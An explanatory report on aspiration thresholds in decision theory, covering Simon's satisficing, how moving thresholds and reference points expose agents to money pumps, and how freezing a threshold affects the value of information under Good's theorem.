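# Freezing an aspiration threshold: protection from money pumps and the cost of ignoring new information

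## What is an aspiration threshold, and what does freezing it mean?

In decision theory, an aspiration threshold is the level of outcome that an agent treats as good enough. An agent that chooses by a threshold takes the first option it finds that meets it, rather than searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon named this way of choosing "satisficing".

A moving threshold changes with the agent's holdings, experience or new information. A frozen threshold is fixed in advance, by the agent or whoever sets it, and stays the same whatever later evidence shows. A moving threshold can lead an agent into a series of trades that leaves it worse off, while a frozen one can hold the agent to a standard that turns out to be far too low or out of reach.

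### Simon's satisficing agent

The idea comes from two papers of the 1950s. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to the theory of "economic man", who must attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and, if he maximizes expected value, put a probability on each. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a much simpler payoff function, V(s), which is 1 if outcome s is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The aspiration level is the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. In his example, a homeowner regards $15,000 as an acceptable price for a house, so the aspiration level is $15,000.

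The agent first picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, then searches for an option whose possible outcomes all fall within that set. This saves a great deal of work. From two middle-game chess positions, Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, but that a player who looks only for a clearly winning line needs to examine fewer than 100.

One objection is that a sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both prices were satisfactory. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller never gets to compare the two. He also argued that even if the seller has a fuller payoff function, W(s), that distinguishes many levels of outcome, the two-valued V(s) may approximate it well enough if each additional gain matters less than the last.

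This fuller function is an example of what this report calls underlying utility, the value that the threshold stands in for. It may belong to the agent or to whoever set the threshold, as when an owner tells a broker to accept any offer over $15,000 and privately hopes for more. If reaching $15,000 is all that anyone cares about, there is no underlying utility, and a seller who stops there has lost nothing, whatever the next buyer would have paid. The same seller may have made an expensive mistake if the threshold stands in for something else. Simon doubted that people generally have the weights needed to compare everything they want on one scale, so the underlying utility may be vague or partly unknown even to whoever has it.

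The word "satisficing" does not appear in Simon's 1955 paper. *Satisficing*, a survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), traces it to his 1956 sequel, in which an organism with very limited mental powers survives by using a satisficing strategy suited to its environment.

### How aspirations adapt

Simon intended the threshold to change. In his 1955 paper he offered what he called a "vague principle": the aspiration level rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it finds them with difficulty. This adjustment matters because the two-step procedure doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists. If repeated failure lowers the aspiration level, some option will eventually qualify. An agent can also respond to failure by searching more widely without lowering its aspiration level. Simon called agents more persistent the more they relied on wider search.

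The paper's appendix works out how a perfectly informed seller would sell the house. The rational acceptance price on any day is what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and setting the best possible prices from the next day on. If the seller must sell by some last day, the prices can be found by working backwards. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be $10,000 or $20,000. On the third day the seller takes whatever comes, which is worth $15,000 on average, so the acceptance price on the second day is $15,000. Waiting for the second day is therefore worth the average of $20,000 and $15,000, so the acceptance price on the first day is $17,500. The price falls from day to day, but the seller can write down the whole schedule before the first offer, and nothing that happens during the sale changes it.

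Few sellers know the distribution of offers. Simon's ordinary seller starts with a high price, watches what people offer and adjusts up or down until an acceptable offer comes in, without calculating a probability. Adjusting the aspiration lets this seller learn about the market. Used-car dealers behave much like this, according to Artinger and colleagues, who cite a 2016 study of online car sales by two of them. Nearly all dealers start high and cut the price at fixed intervals, usually by a set margin, until the car sells. They cut sooner where the population is dense and there are many rival dealers, because they find out faster there that a price is too high.

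In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon restated the principle by saying that aspirations rise in a benign environment and fall in a harsher one. He added that, in the long run, choice with aspirations that adapt in this way might even be equivalent to optimal choice once the costs of search are counted, but he gave no proof of this in the lecture.

The economist Reinhard Selten extended the idea to agents with several goals that they cannot trade off against one another, such as profit and market share. *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011) describes his aspiration adaptation theory, in which the agent sets a level for each goal and ranks the goals by urgency. The agent does not know at first which combinations of levels are feasible, but it can check one combination at a time. If the current combination is feasible, the agent raises the most urgent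 goal by one step, or a less urgent one if that fails. If the combination is not feasible, the agent retreats a step. It stops and acts when it reaches a feasible combination that no single step can improve. In Selten's experiments, most of the participants' adjustments followed this pattern.

### Reference points, money pumps and plans

An aspiration threshold is one kind of reference point, the level against which an agent judges outcomes as gains or losses. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, list several others, including the default choice, a social norm and past consumption. Expectations can also serve as reference points, but Golman and Loewenstein (2012), in *Expectations and Aspirations*, distinguish them from aspirations. A person can expect a good outcome without aspiring to it, and can aspire to an outcome they think has almost no chance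 of happening. The difference matters for freezing because a rational expectation must change with the evidence, while an aspiration need not. A person who keeps an aspiration against the odds has not thereby made an error about the facts.

A moving reference point can cause trouble, and the standard illustration is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it with a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a dollar to move to a computer he prefers. He starts with computer C and $100, and after three trades he has computer C and $97. Alex's circular preferences never change, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that a shifting reference point can produce the same circling. If an agent prefers y when x is its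 reference point and x when y is, and each choice becomes its new reference point, it will switch back and forth for as long as someone offers the trade.

Diachronic consistency means carrying out a plan one chose earlier. The encyclopedia describes a saver who sincerely plans for retirement but, whenever the moment to save arrives, spends the money on one more trivial indulgence. The saver's preferences reverse as the temptation gets close, even though no trader is exploiting the saver and no new information has arrived. A frozen threshold prevents only one kind of failure to follow a plan, in which the agent drops it because its standard of "good enough" has changed since it made the plan.

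### What a frozen agent can still learn

An agent with a frozen threshold can still learn which options meet it. Suppose Simon's homeowner has permanently set the threshold at $15,000. One buyer offers $15,500, and the buyer's bank confirms the loan. Another offers $17,000, but the seller learns that this buyer has backed out of two purchases this year. The seller uses all of this information without changing the threshold. Simon's 1955 model already allowed for such learning. Its agent knows from the start which outcomes are satisfactory but not which options lead to them, and gathers information only on options that look as if they might. Simon wrote that once the agent finds an option that is certain to satisfy, it can be sure that more information would not improve its choice. This is true as measured by V, but not necessarily by W, since another week on the market might have brought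 $25,000.

Now suppose that three similar houses on the same street sell for $40,000 each, or that the town's main employer closes and no house sells for more than $9,000. Either event is news about what price is achievable. Simon's adaptive seller would raise the acceptance price in the first case and lower it in the second, while the frozen seller would keep it at $15,000 in both.

The same fact can bear on both how to reach a threshold and where to set it. Freezing the threshold rules out only the second use. After the sales at $9,000, a seller whose threshold is frozen at $15,000 may infer that the next local buyer is unlikely to offer that much and advertise in another town, but may not lower the threshold to $9,000. After the sales at $40,000, the seller can be more confident that an offer of $15,000 will come, and will still accept it when it does. The value of information, which is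 how much an agent expects to gain by seeing a piece of evidence before it chooses, therefore depends on where its threshold stands.

### A sure 50 or a gamble

In a smaller example, an agent chooses between a sure 50 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is strictly between 0 and 1. The agent picks whichever option is more likely to reach its threshold.

Simon's two-step procedure would settle only some cases of this choice. With a threshold of 40, the sure 50 qualifies and the gamble does not, because it may pay 0. With a threshold of 80, neither option is certain to reach it. Simon's agent would then search more widely or lower its aspiration, but an agent with two options and a frozen threshold can do neither, so it needs a rule for risky options. Picking the option more likely to reach the threshold is a natural extension of Simon's two-valued payoff.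 Because V is 1 when the threshold is reached and 0 when it is missed, an option's expected payoff under V equals its probability of reaching the threshold. Artinger and colleagues note this equivalence and cite an early model by Karl Borch, published in 1968, in which the decision-maker minimizes the probability of bankruptcy.

| Threshold | Chance that the sure 50 reaches it | Chance that the gamble reaches it | Choice |
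|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | p | Sure 50 |
| 80 | 0 | p | Gamble |

Any threshold above 0 and up to 50 gives the same choice as 40, and any threshold above 50 and up to 100 gives the same choice as 80, whatever the odds. With a threshold of 40 the agent takes the sure 50 over a 99% chance of 100, and with a threshold of 80 it gives up the sure 50 for a 1% chance of 100. An agent that maximized its average payoff would compare 50 with 100p and prefer the gamble only when p is above one half.

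Artinger and colleagues regard this coarseness as the main problem with such models. They describe one attempt to fix it, a 2008 model by Enrico Diecidue and Jeroen van de Ven. It starts with an option's ordinary expected utility, adds a bonus μ times the probability of reaching the aspiration level, and subtracts a penalty λ times the probability of missing it. If utility is simply money and μ and λ are both 25, an agent with a threshold of 80 takes the gamble once p exceeds one third, while an agent with a threshold of 40 takes it only once p exceeds two thirds. The threshold still affects the choice, but so do the odds. The plain rule is less realistic but easier to reason with, since the choice depends only on the threshold.

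### The problem

The offers are the same whether the threshold is 40 or 80. If the agent's threshold moves between those levels while the offers stand, its preference reverses, and a trader who can predict or cause the move can charge it for each switch. Freezing the threshold prevents this particular reversal. But an agent fixed at 40 will keep accepting 50 after learning that it could easily have 200, and an agent fixed at 80 will keep gambling after learning that sums above 50 almost never come. The risks of exploitation and of ignoring new information depend on who is offering the trades, how much the agent knew when it set the threshold, and what underlying utility, if any, the threshold stands in for. Between freezing the threshold and letting it move freely, an agent could adopt a contingent threshold, a rule fixed in advance that sets the level according to the evidence, much as Simon's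 informed seller can write down a price for each day before the sale begins. The agent would have to foresee the evidence well enough to write the rule, and then keep to it.

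## How is a moving threshold exploited, and how much does freezing stop?

Suppose an agent holds a sure 50 and could instead hold a gamble that pays 100 or nothing with equal chances. A trader will swap either one for the other at any time for a fee of 1, and the draw happens only after trading stops. The agent counts the fees as part of its outcome and accepts a swap only if the swap raises its chance of reaching its threshold.

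### The threshold pump

The agent's threshold starts at 40, then rises to 80 when it hears that a colleague has made 80 in an unrelated venture. The news has no bearing on either option, but the sure 50 now falls short, while the gamble pays 99 half the time after a fee of 1, so the agent pays the fee and takes the gamble. Next it hears that another colleague was content with 40, and its threshold falls back to 40. The gamble reaches 40 only half the time, while swapping back guarantees 48, so the agent pays another 1 and returns to its original option, having lost 2 in fees.

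| Swap offered | Threshold | Chance if it refuses | Chance if it accepts | Agent then holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80 | 0 | ½ | Gamble, less 1 |
| 2nd | 40 | ½ | 1 | Sure 48 |
| 10th | 40 | ½ | 1 | Sure 40 |
| 11th | 80 | 0 | ½ | Gamble, less 11 |
| 12th | 40 | ½ | 0 | Gamble, less 11 (it refuses) |

The pump runs for five full cycles. By then the agent has paid 10 and its sure amount has fallen to 40, which still meets the threshold. If the news keeps coming, the agent buys the gamble once more and then refuses to switch back to the sure amount, which would be only 38. It ends with a gamble that pays 89 or loses 11. It refuses only because it counts the fees. An agent that kept them in a separate mental account would keep paying until it ran out of money.

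An agent that follows Diecidue and van de Ven's softer model also cycles, so the coarseness of the rule is not the cause. With the same bonus and penalty of 25 as before, the agent accepts the gamble at even odds when its threshold is 80 but not when it is 40. It also stops after five cycles.

Freezing the threshold stops the agent from trading in circles. An agent frozen at 80 pays 1 for the gamble and keeps it, while one frozen at 40 never pays. With a fixed threshold, the agent accepts only swaps that raise its chance of reaching that threshold. Having its original holding and less money cannot raise that chance, so no series of accepted swaps can leave the agent in that position.

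This argument takes the odds as given. If new evidence instead favours first one gamble and then another, an agent with a frozen threshold may pay to switch and then pay to switch back. But each fee buys a better chance of reaching the threshold, given the current evidence, and a trader who knows no more than the agent cannot predict which gamble the next piece of evidence will favour. An agent that maximized its average payoff could also pay both fees.

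### What foresight adds

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets a stricter standard for pumps meant to show irrationality. The agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole series of offers in advance. Losing money to someone better informed need not be a fault. Gustafsson also holds the agent's preferences constant, and remarks that revising them does not seem irrational. In the threshold pump, the preferences change and the agent does not see the offers coming, so its losses do not by themselves show that it is irrational.

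Suppose the agent does foresee one full cycle. With its threshold at 80, it predicts that the threshold will fall and that it will then pay to go back, ending with 48. Buying the gamble therefore gives it no chance of reaching 80, so it refuses, which stops the pump.

The trader can adapt, though. While the threshold is still 40, he announces that he will offer the gamble for no fee tomorrow, just after the news that will raise the threshold to 80, unless the agent pays him 1 today. The agent predicts that tomorrow it would take the gamble, which reaches 40 only half the time, so it pays the 1 and would have paid as much as 10. It ends with 49 when it could have kept 50 by refusing both offers.

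Gustafsson describes a pump with the same structure for an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent starts with A and can pay a small fee to keep it and end the trading. If it declines, it can swap A for B, and if it declines that, it can swap A for C. Working backwards, the agent sees that it would take C instead of A at the last step, so it would take B at the step before instead of ending up with C. It would rather have A minus the fee than B, so it pays at once to keep A. Foresight leads both agents to pay for protection against their own later choices. The agent whose threshold is frozen at 40 knows that it will turn the gamble down tomorrow, so it has no reason to pay.

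### A reference point that follows what the agent owns

A threshold that moves with a person's holdings can be exploited without any outside news. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) proposed a model in which people judge bundles of goods from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. The model also allows each further unit of loss to hurt less than the one before. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) showed that these assumptions permit a cycle of trades.

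Their example has two goods and three bundles: (1,3), meaning one unit of the first good and three of the second, (2,2) and (3,1). The value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its gains and losses from the reference point:

| Change from the reference point | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good | −14 | −13 | 12 | 13 |
| Second good | −18 | −10 | 9 | 17 |

An agent that owns (1,3) and takes it as its reference point sees (2,2) as a gain of 12 and a loss of 10, so it swaps. Then (2,2) becomes its reference point, and (3,1) also offers a gain of 12 and a loss of 10, so it swaps again. From (3,1), returning directly to (1,3) means a gain of 17 and a loss of 14, so it swaps back. The agent gives up in one swap what it gained in two because losing two units of the first good hurts only slightly more than losing one. Munro and Sugden foresaw an "endless pass-the-parcel circulation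 of goods", limited only by the costs of trading. A trader who charges a small enough fee for each swap has a money pump.

Now hold the reference point still at each bundle in turn, and let the agent trade as before.

| Frozen reference point | Value of (1,3) | Value of (2,2) | Value of (3,1) | Agent stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3) | 0 | 2 | −5 | (2,2) |
| (2,2) | −4 | 0 | 2 | (3,1) |
| (3,1) | 3 | −4 | 0 | (1,3) |

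Freezing stops the cycle every time, but the agent's final bundle depends on when it froze. The three frozen agents also disagree about which of them did well, and each ends with the bundle that one of the others ranks last. If there is an underlying utility behind these choices, the freezing date determines the outcome regardless of it. The outcome of the threshold pump also depends on the freezing date. An agent that freezes before the first piece of news keeps its 50, while one that freezes just afterwards spends 1 on a gamble.

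A few minutes of ownership seems to be enough to shift a reference point. Munro and Sugden recount a 1989 experiment in which Jack Knetsch gave some people coffee mugs and others chocolate bars, then let them exchange a few minutes later. People in both groups tended to keep what they had received. Munro and Sugden also cite some evidence, from George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler, that people fail to predict how a change in their holdings will change their preferences. People whose reference points follow ownership may therefore often lack the foresight that stops the simple threshold pump.

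### Reference points that move without a pump

Munro and Sugden wanted a theory that kept moving reference points but excluded cycles, so they imposed a condition called weak acyclicity. Under this condition, if an agent moves from bundle x to bundle y through a series of swaps, each acceptable given what it owned at the time, it does not strictly prefer x once it owns y. A money pump would break this condition because it takes the agent from x to x less some fees, and the agent would then rather have x.

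The main example of preferences that meet the condition is a family of utility functions. In one simple member of it, the agent ranks bundles (x₁, x₂) from a reference point (r₁, r₂) by the sum r₁/√x₁ + r₂/√x₂, where a smaller sum is better. The reference point is the bundle the agent owns. If it owns (1,4), that bundle scores 3 and (4,1) scores 4.5, so it keeps (1,4). If it owns (4,1), the scores swap and it keeps (4,1). The preference reverses when the reference point moves, but a trader can't profit from this because each reversal favours the bundle the agent already owns.

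The agent still trades when a swap is good enough. From (1,4) it accepts (3,3), which scores about 2.9. It will not then return, because (1,4) now scores 4.5, which is worse than the 3.5 or so for (3,3). Every swap the agent accepts raises √x₁ + √x₂, which does not depend on the reference point. Munro and Sugden call this quantity the agent's long-run utility. It is 3 for (1,4) and (4,1), and about 3.5 for (3,3). Like the frozen agent's chance of reaching its threshold, it only rises, so the agent cannot come back to where it started with less. Freezing the reference point is therefore sufficient but not necessary to prevent a pump.

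Even under weak acyclicity, an agent can lose money when its threshold moves. Suppose it owns (1,4) and can choose freely between (2, 3.5) and (3,3). From (1,4), these score about 2.85 and 2.89 respectively, so it takes (2, 3.5). Once it owns (2, 3.5), the scores are about 3.3 and 3.2, and it prefers (3,3), so it will pay a small fee for a bundle it could have had for free. Sagi's *Anchored preference relations* (2006) examines a condition meant to rule out this kind of regret when the status quo is the reference point. He found that a surprising number of models violate it, including cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of choice under risk. Munro and Sugden's functions also violate it, because their indifference curves are smooth and more is always better. Sagi also found a class of reference-dependent preferences that satisfy it.

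An agent with its reference point frozen at (1,4) would stay with (2, 3.5) and never pay the fee. It would also never reach (3,3), which has the higher long-run utility.

Weak acyclicity restricts reference points that follow holdings, so it doesn't protect an agent whose threshold moves with news. That agent needs some limit on how the threshold responds to news. In the example with thresholds of 40 and 80, the pump would end after one payment if the threshold could only rise.

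### What freezing leaves open

Freezing limits how often the agent pays for the same round trip, but not how much it pays each time. The agent frozen at 80 pays for the gamble only once. The trader charged 1, but the agent would have paid 20, since a win would still leave it with 80. At that price, the gamble nets 80 or -20, an average of 30. That is 20 less than the sure 50, and the loss is twice what the pump took in five cycles.

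The agent frozen at 40 can be exploited in a different way if it is indifferent between all amounts that meet its threshold. A trader can offer it 49 for its guaranteed 50, then 48 for the 49, and so on down to 40. The agent loses 10 in total, as in the pump, even though its threshold never moved.

Whether the agent accepts the trader's swaps depends on how it breaks ties. If it accepts swaps that make no difference to it, it trades all the way down to the threshold. If it tosses a coin, it ends up there too, because the trader repeats each offer until the agent accepts and never offers a swap back up. The rule used so far, to accept only swaps that raise the chance of success, prevents this but also makes the agent refuse a free swap from 50 to 60. Preferring more money when the chances are equal fixes both problems, but it does not help when the chances differ. An agent with its threshold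 frozen at 40 would swap a 99% chance of 1,000 for a sure 40, losing 950 on average, because the swap raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%.

A fixed threshold can at least limit the harm from a series of choices that each look worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's puzzle about a man attached to a device with 1,001 settings of electric current. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each increase looks worth taking, yet he ends up in excruciating pain. If he had fixed in advance the highest setting he would tolerate and kept to it, he would have stopped there.

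A seller can also bring a satisficer down to its threshold without a series of swaps. Papi (2013), in *Satisficing and Maximizing Consumers in a Monopolistic Screening Model*, studied a single seller facing a buyer who accepts any product that meets a maximum price and a minimum quality. A seller who knows both limits supplies a product exactly at them. A seller who doesn't know whether the buyer is a satisficer or a maximizer can often still do this by designing a second product that the maximizer will take and the satisficer will reject, such as one with higher quality at a price just over the satisficer's limit. The satisficer gets more than the minimum only when maximizers are common enough and the product the seller would make for them beats the satisficer's limits on both price and quality.

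Whether the buyer has lost anything depends on the reasons for the limits. A buyer who learned the limit the homeowner had given the broker would offer exactly $15,000, at the owner's expense, not the broker's.

Papi's model takes the satisficer's limits as given, but a later paper, *Price Competition with Satisficing Consumers* (Papi, 2017), lets sellers influence them. Two firms make the same product at no cost, and each chooses a price between 0 and 1 and either a high or a low level of marketing. The consumer starts at a randomly chosen firm and looks at the other only if the first firm's price exceeds his aspiration price, the highest price he finds satisfactory. If both firms choose high marketing, his aspiration price is 1 and he never looks further. If both choose low, it is 0 and he always compares. If only the firm he starts at chooses high marketing, his aspiration price is an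 intermediate value, α. Papi's examples of such marketing include showing a bicycle next to a worse one and announcing that stock is running out.

If the consumer always compared prices, the firms would undercut each other until neither made a profit. As it is, a firm that chooses high marketing and charges α earns at least α/2 on average, whatever its rival does, because half the time the consumer starts at that firm and stops there. In equilibrium, firms that choose high marketing also charge higher prices on average.

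A consumer who fixed his aspiration price before seeing any marketing would be immune to it. If he fixed it just afterwards, he would carry the inflated price into every later purchase, while a consumer whose aspiration moved might recover once the marketing stopped. Freezing therefore makes the moment just before the freeze the most valuable time to influence the agent, because the freeze preserves the effect.

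A satisficer can also be exploited through the order in which options arrive, and freezing its aspiration level does not prevent this. Papi notes that a satisficer's choices are inconsistent, in the economist's sense that no fixed ranking could explain them, if and only if the aspiration level or the order of inspection varies. An agent with a frozen threshold of 40 that takes the first satisfactory offer will take 45 if it sees 45 first and 90 if it sees 90 first, so whoever arranges the offers can decide which one it takes.

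### Do real people go round in circles?

Thresholds seem to move in ordinary life. The decision theorists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1994), in *Reaction to Price Changes and Aspiration Level Adjustments*, argue that a satisficing consumer has an aspiration level for every product, and that adjusting it changes the preferences revealed by his choices. But a change in preferences need not become a cycle. Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence for the cycles that their numerical example produces, and did not find it credible that such cycles are a normal part of behaviour.

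Munro and Sugden's reason is that whatever causes reference-point effects seems to make people reluctant to leave the status quo, and every step of a cycle is a step away from it. In the simplest cycle, an agent prefers whichever of two things it does not own, which is the opposite of what Knetsch saw with the mugs and the chocolate. They also suggest that people who trade in markets may learn not to hold preferences that others can exploit.

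People show other kinds of intransitive preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that work in economics suggests they may be quite common, and cites a 1969 study by Amos Tversky of choices between lotteries. Munro and Sugden attribute that study's results to people ignoring small differences in probability, an effect they say works in the opposite direction to the one in their example. The study is not evidence that moving reference points make people's preferences cycle, and freezing a reference point would not prevent the intransitivity it found.

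The objection is strongest against the ownership-driven cycle. Reluctance to move would also weaken the news-driven pump, but each swap in that pump raises the agent's chance of reaching its current threshold by one half, so only an agent that demanded a larger improvement than that before moving would escape. An agent that follows the plain threshold rule has no such reluctance. A trader could take its money without foreseeing or causing any move in the threshold, by keeping the offer to swap open and collecting the fee each time.

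## What is information worth to an agent whose threshold is frozen?

So far, the agent has known the odds when choosing between a sure 50 and a gamble on 100. Suppose instead that the gamble's chance of paying 100 is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Before it chooses, it can look at a free signal that reveals the true chance.

An agent that maximizes its average payoff gains 20 from seeing the signal. Without it, the gamble has an even chance of paying 100, so it is worth 50 on average, the same as the sure payment. With the signal, the agent takes the gamble when the chance is 0.9, which pays 90 on average, and keeps the sure 50 when the chance is 0.1. The two cases are equally likely, so it averages 70. The signal is worth nothing to an agent whose threshold is frozen at 40 or at 80.

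### Good's theorem

The same calculation gives the value of any signal. Write P(e) for the probability that the signal gives result e, EU(a) for the expected utility of option a before the agent looks, and EU(a | e) for its expected utility after result e. Then:

**Value of the signal = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)**

The first term, 70 in the example, is what the agent expects to get if it looks at the information and then takes the best option given what it sees. The second, 50, is what it expects to get from the option that seems best beforehand.

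The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the value of information is never negative for an agent that maximizes expected utility. His proof answered a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence when a probability based on less evidence is just as correct relative to that evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes several forerunners of Good's result, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson about repeated bets.

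For the proof, let a* be the option that seems best before looking. An agent that looks could still choose a* after every result, and would then expect exactly what it expected without looking. But it takes the best option for each result, which is at least as good as a* given that result, so the average over all results is at least as high. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing a tax regime from a fixed list. If it can pick the best regime for each state separately, total income will be at least as high as under the best single regime for the whole country.

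Information has positive value only if different results would lead the agent to different choices. That value is an average, so the agent can still do worse in a particular case by acting on the information. When the signal shows a 0.9 chance of winning, the agent takes the gamble and still ends up with nothing one time in ten, when it could have had 50.

### What the theorem assumes

Information counts as free only if you give up nothing to get it, including time and other opportunities. Getting it must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with a film in which Costello, of Abbott and Costello, checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

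The agent must also be certain that it will revise its probabilities by the standard rule, conditionalization, and then choose the option with the highest expected utility. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser, who revises his probabilities correctly but then picks the worst option. An agent that expects to choose badly after learning more may have a good reason not to learn more.

Ahmed and Salow question whether an agent can always tell what it has learned. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand, which points in one of 60 numbered directions. A person who glances at it can narrow the direction to three neighbouring positions. The true position is the middle one, but she cannot tell this because she does not know which three positions her evidence leaves open. If the hand points to an odd number, two of the three positions are even, so the glance misleads her by making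 an even number seem twice as likely as an odd one. If it points to an even number, the glance makes an odd number seem twice as likely.

She is now offered two bets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the number is odd and the other pays a dollar if it is even. Without looking, she would buy neither bet, but after looking she buys the one that is certain to lose. A frozen threshold does not protect her. If she is aiming for a profit of 40 cents, either bet gives her a 50% chance before she looks, and looking reduces that chance to zero. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether a glance works like this. If it does, even an agent with stable preferences can have a reason to refuse free information.

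### A threshold as a utility function with one step

An agent that maximizes its chance of reaching a frozen threshold is maximizing the expected value of Simon's two-valued payoff, a utility function with a single step. Good's theorem therefore applies, so the agent never expects free information to lower its chance of reaching the threshold, though the information may not raise it either.

| Agent | Choice without the signal | Choice if the signal shows 0.9 | Choice if the signal shows 0.1 | Average payoff with the signal | Value of the signal by the agent's own standard |
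|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes average payoff | Either | Gamble | Sure 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Frozen at 40 | Sure 50 | Sure 50 | Sure 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Frozen at 80 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | 50 | 0 |

The agent frozen at 40 is already certain of success, so learning about the gamble can't improve its chances. The agent frozen at 80 takes the gamble whatever the signal shows. Its chance of success is 0.5 before it sees the signal and either 0.9 or 0.1 afterward, which average to 0.5, so the signal doesn't improve its chances either.

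Skyrms explains the theorem with a graph, and the same kind of graph shows why the signal is worthless to a frozen agent. It plots the expected utility of the agent's best option against the gamble's chance of paying. For an agent that maximizes its average payoff, the line is flat at 50 until the chance reaches one half, then rises to 100. The signal moves the agent's estimate from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, where the line is at 50 and 90. Their average is 70, which is 20 more than the line's height at 0.5. For the agent frozen at 40, the line is flat at 1, and for the agent frozen at 80, it rises steadily from 0 to 1. Both lines are straight, so the average height after a signal equals the height at the agent's original estimate. No signal about the gamble's odds, however accurate, has any value to either agent.

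### When the frozen agent does want information

*Making Information More Valuable* (2022) studies which changes to a decision problem make information worth more. For the agent whose threshold is frozen at 80, one such change is to replace the sure 50 with a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing, which gives the agent a second way to reach 80. With the signal, the agent takes the gamble when the gamble's chance of success is 0.9 and the coin toss when it is 0.1. The agent's chance of reaching 80 then rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and its average payoff rises from 50 to 70.

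The agent may also pay far too much for such a signal. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* (Abbas and Hazen, 2025) distinguishes the increase in expected utility that a signal brings from its buying price, the most the agent should pay for it. Within a single decision, the two measures rank signals in the same order if the utility function is linear or exponential. The frozen agent's utility function is a step, so the two rankings can differ. The agent frozen at 80 would pay up to 20 for the signal, as it would for the gamble. Suppose the signal only reveals whether the gamble's chance of success is 0.55 or 0.45. The agent's chance of success then rises from 0.5 to just 0.525, which adds 2.5 to its average payoff, but it would still pay 20.

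### Whose loss is the missing 20?

In the original example, both frozen agents average 50 when they could average 70. Whether that difference is a real loss depends on what the threshold represents. A traveller who needs 40 for the last train home, and has no other use for money tonight, loses nothing by ignoring the signal. Her utility really is a step function, so 100 is worth no more to her than 50.

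If the threshold is a shortcut for a fuller utility function that the agent also has, as in Simon's account of the house seller, the agent is worse off by its own standards. It may not notice the loss, because finding out that the signal was worth 20 would take the calculation that the threshold was meant to avoid.

The loss may also fall on someone else, as with the homeowner and the broker. Organizations often use targets to delegate decisions, and Abbas and Hazen note that they would like the projects a division picks to meet its targets to also maximize the value of the whole organization. In *Normative target-based decision making*, Abbas and Matheson (2005) introduced a target called the aspiration equivalent and showed that choosing between lotteries by this target is consistent with maximizing expected utility. They argue that it suits both sides when an executive delegates to a manager.

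In the example with the signal, no single fixed threshold suits an executive who cares about the average payoff. When the signal shows 0.9, she wants the choice that a threshold of 80 produces, and when it shows 0.1, she wants the choice that a threshold of 40 produces. She would pay up to 20 for the signal if she were making the decision herself, but a manager whose threshold is frozen at either number has no reason to read it.

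### An agent that is unsure of its threshold

The agent that maximizes its average payoff also has a fixed utility function, but it gains from the signal because that function distinguishes between payoffs of 0, 50 and 100. An agent with a threshold of 40 treats 50 and 100 as equally good, and one with a threshold of 80 treats 0 and 50 as equally bad.

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, showed how to get from a threshold to a fuller utility function. They let the agent be uncertain about its target, T, and choose the option most likely to meet it. The utility of an outcome x is then the probability that x meets the target:

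**U(x) = P(x ≥ T)**

Maximizing expected utility is equivalent to maximizing the chance of meeting some uncertain target, provided that the target is independent of the outcomes of the agent's options. For example, if the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the utility of x is x/100, and the agent maximizes its average payoff. A frozen threshold is the special case in which the agent is certain of its target. LiCalzi (1998), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, starts from that case and reaches the same equivalence for choices about money.

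The signal can be useful if the agent is unsure which of two values its target has. Suppose the agent thinks its target is equally likely to be 40 or 80, and will not find out which before it chooses. The sure 50 meets the target half the time, and the gamble meets it whenever it pays. The agent therefore takes the gamble when the signal shows 0.9 and the sure 50 when it shows 0.1. This raises its chance of meeting the target from 0.5 to 0.7, and it averages 70. The signal becomes less valuable as the agent grows more certain. If the agent is 80% sure that the target is 40, the signal adds only 0.05 to its chance of meeting it, and at 90% or more it adds nothing.

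Bordley and LiCalzi point out that government contractors often have exact specifications to meet, while commercial firms usually have to guess what their customers require. A contractor that knows its specification is 40 can safely ignore the signal, but a firm that treats its guess as certain and ignores the signal gives up something it wants.

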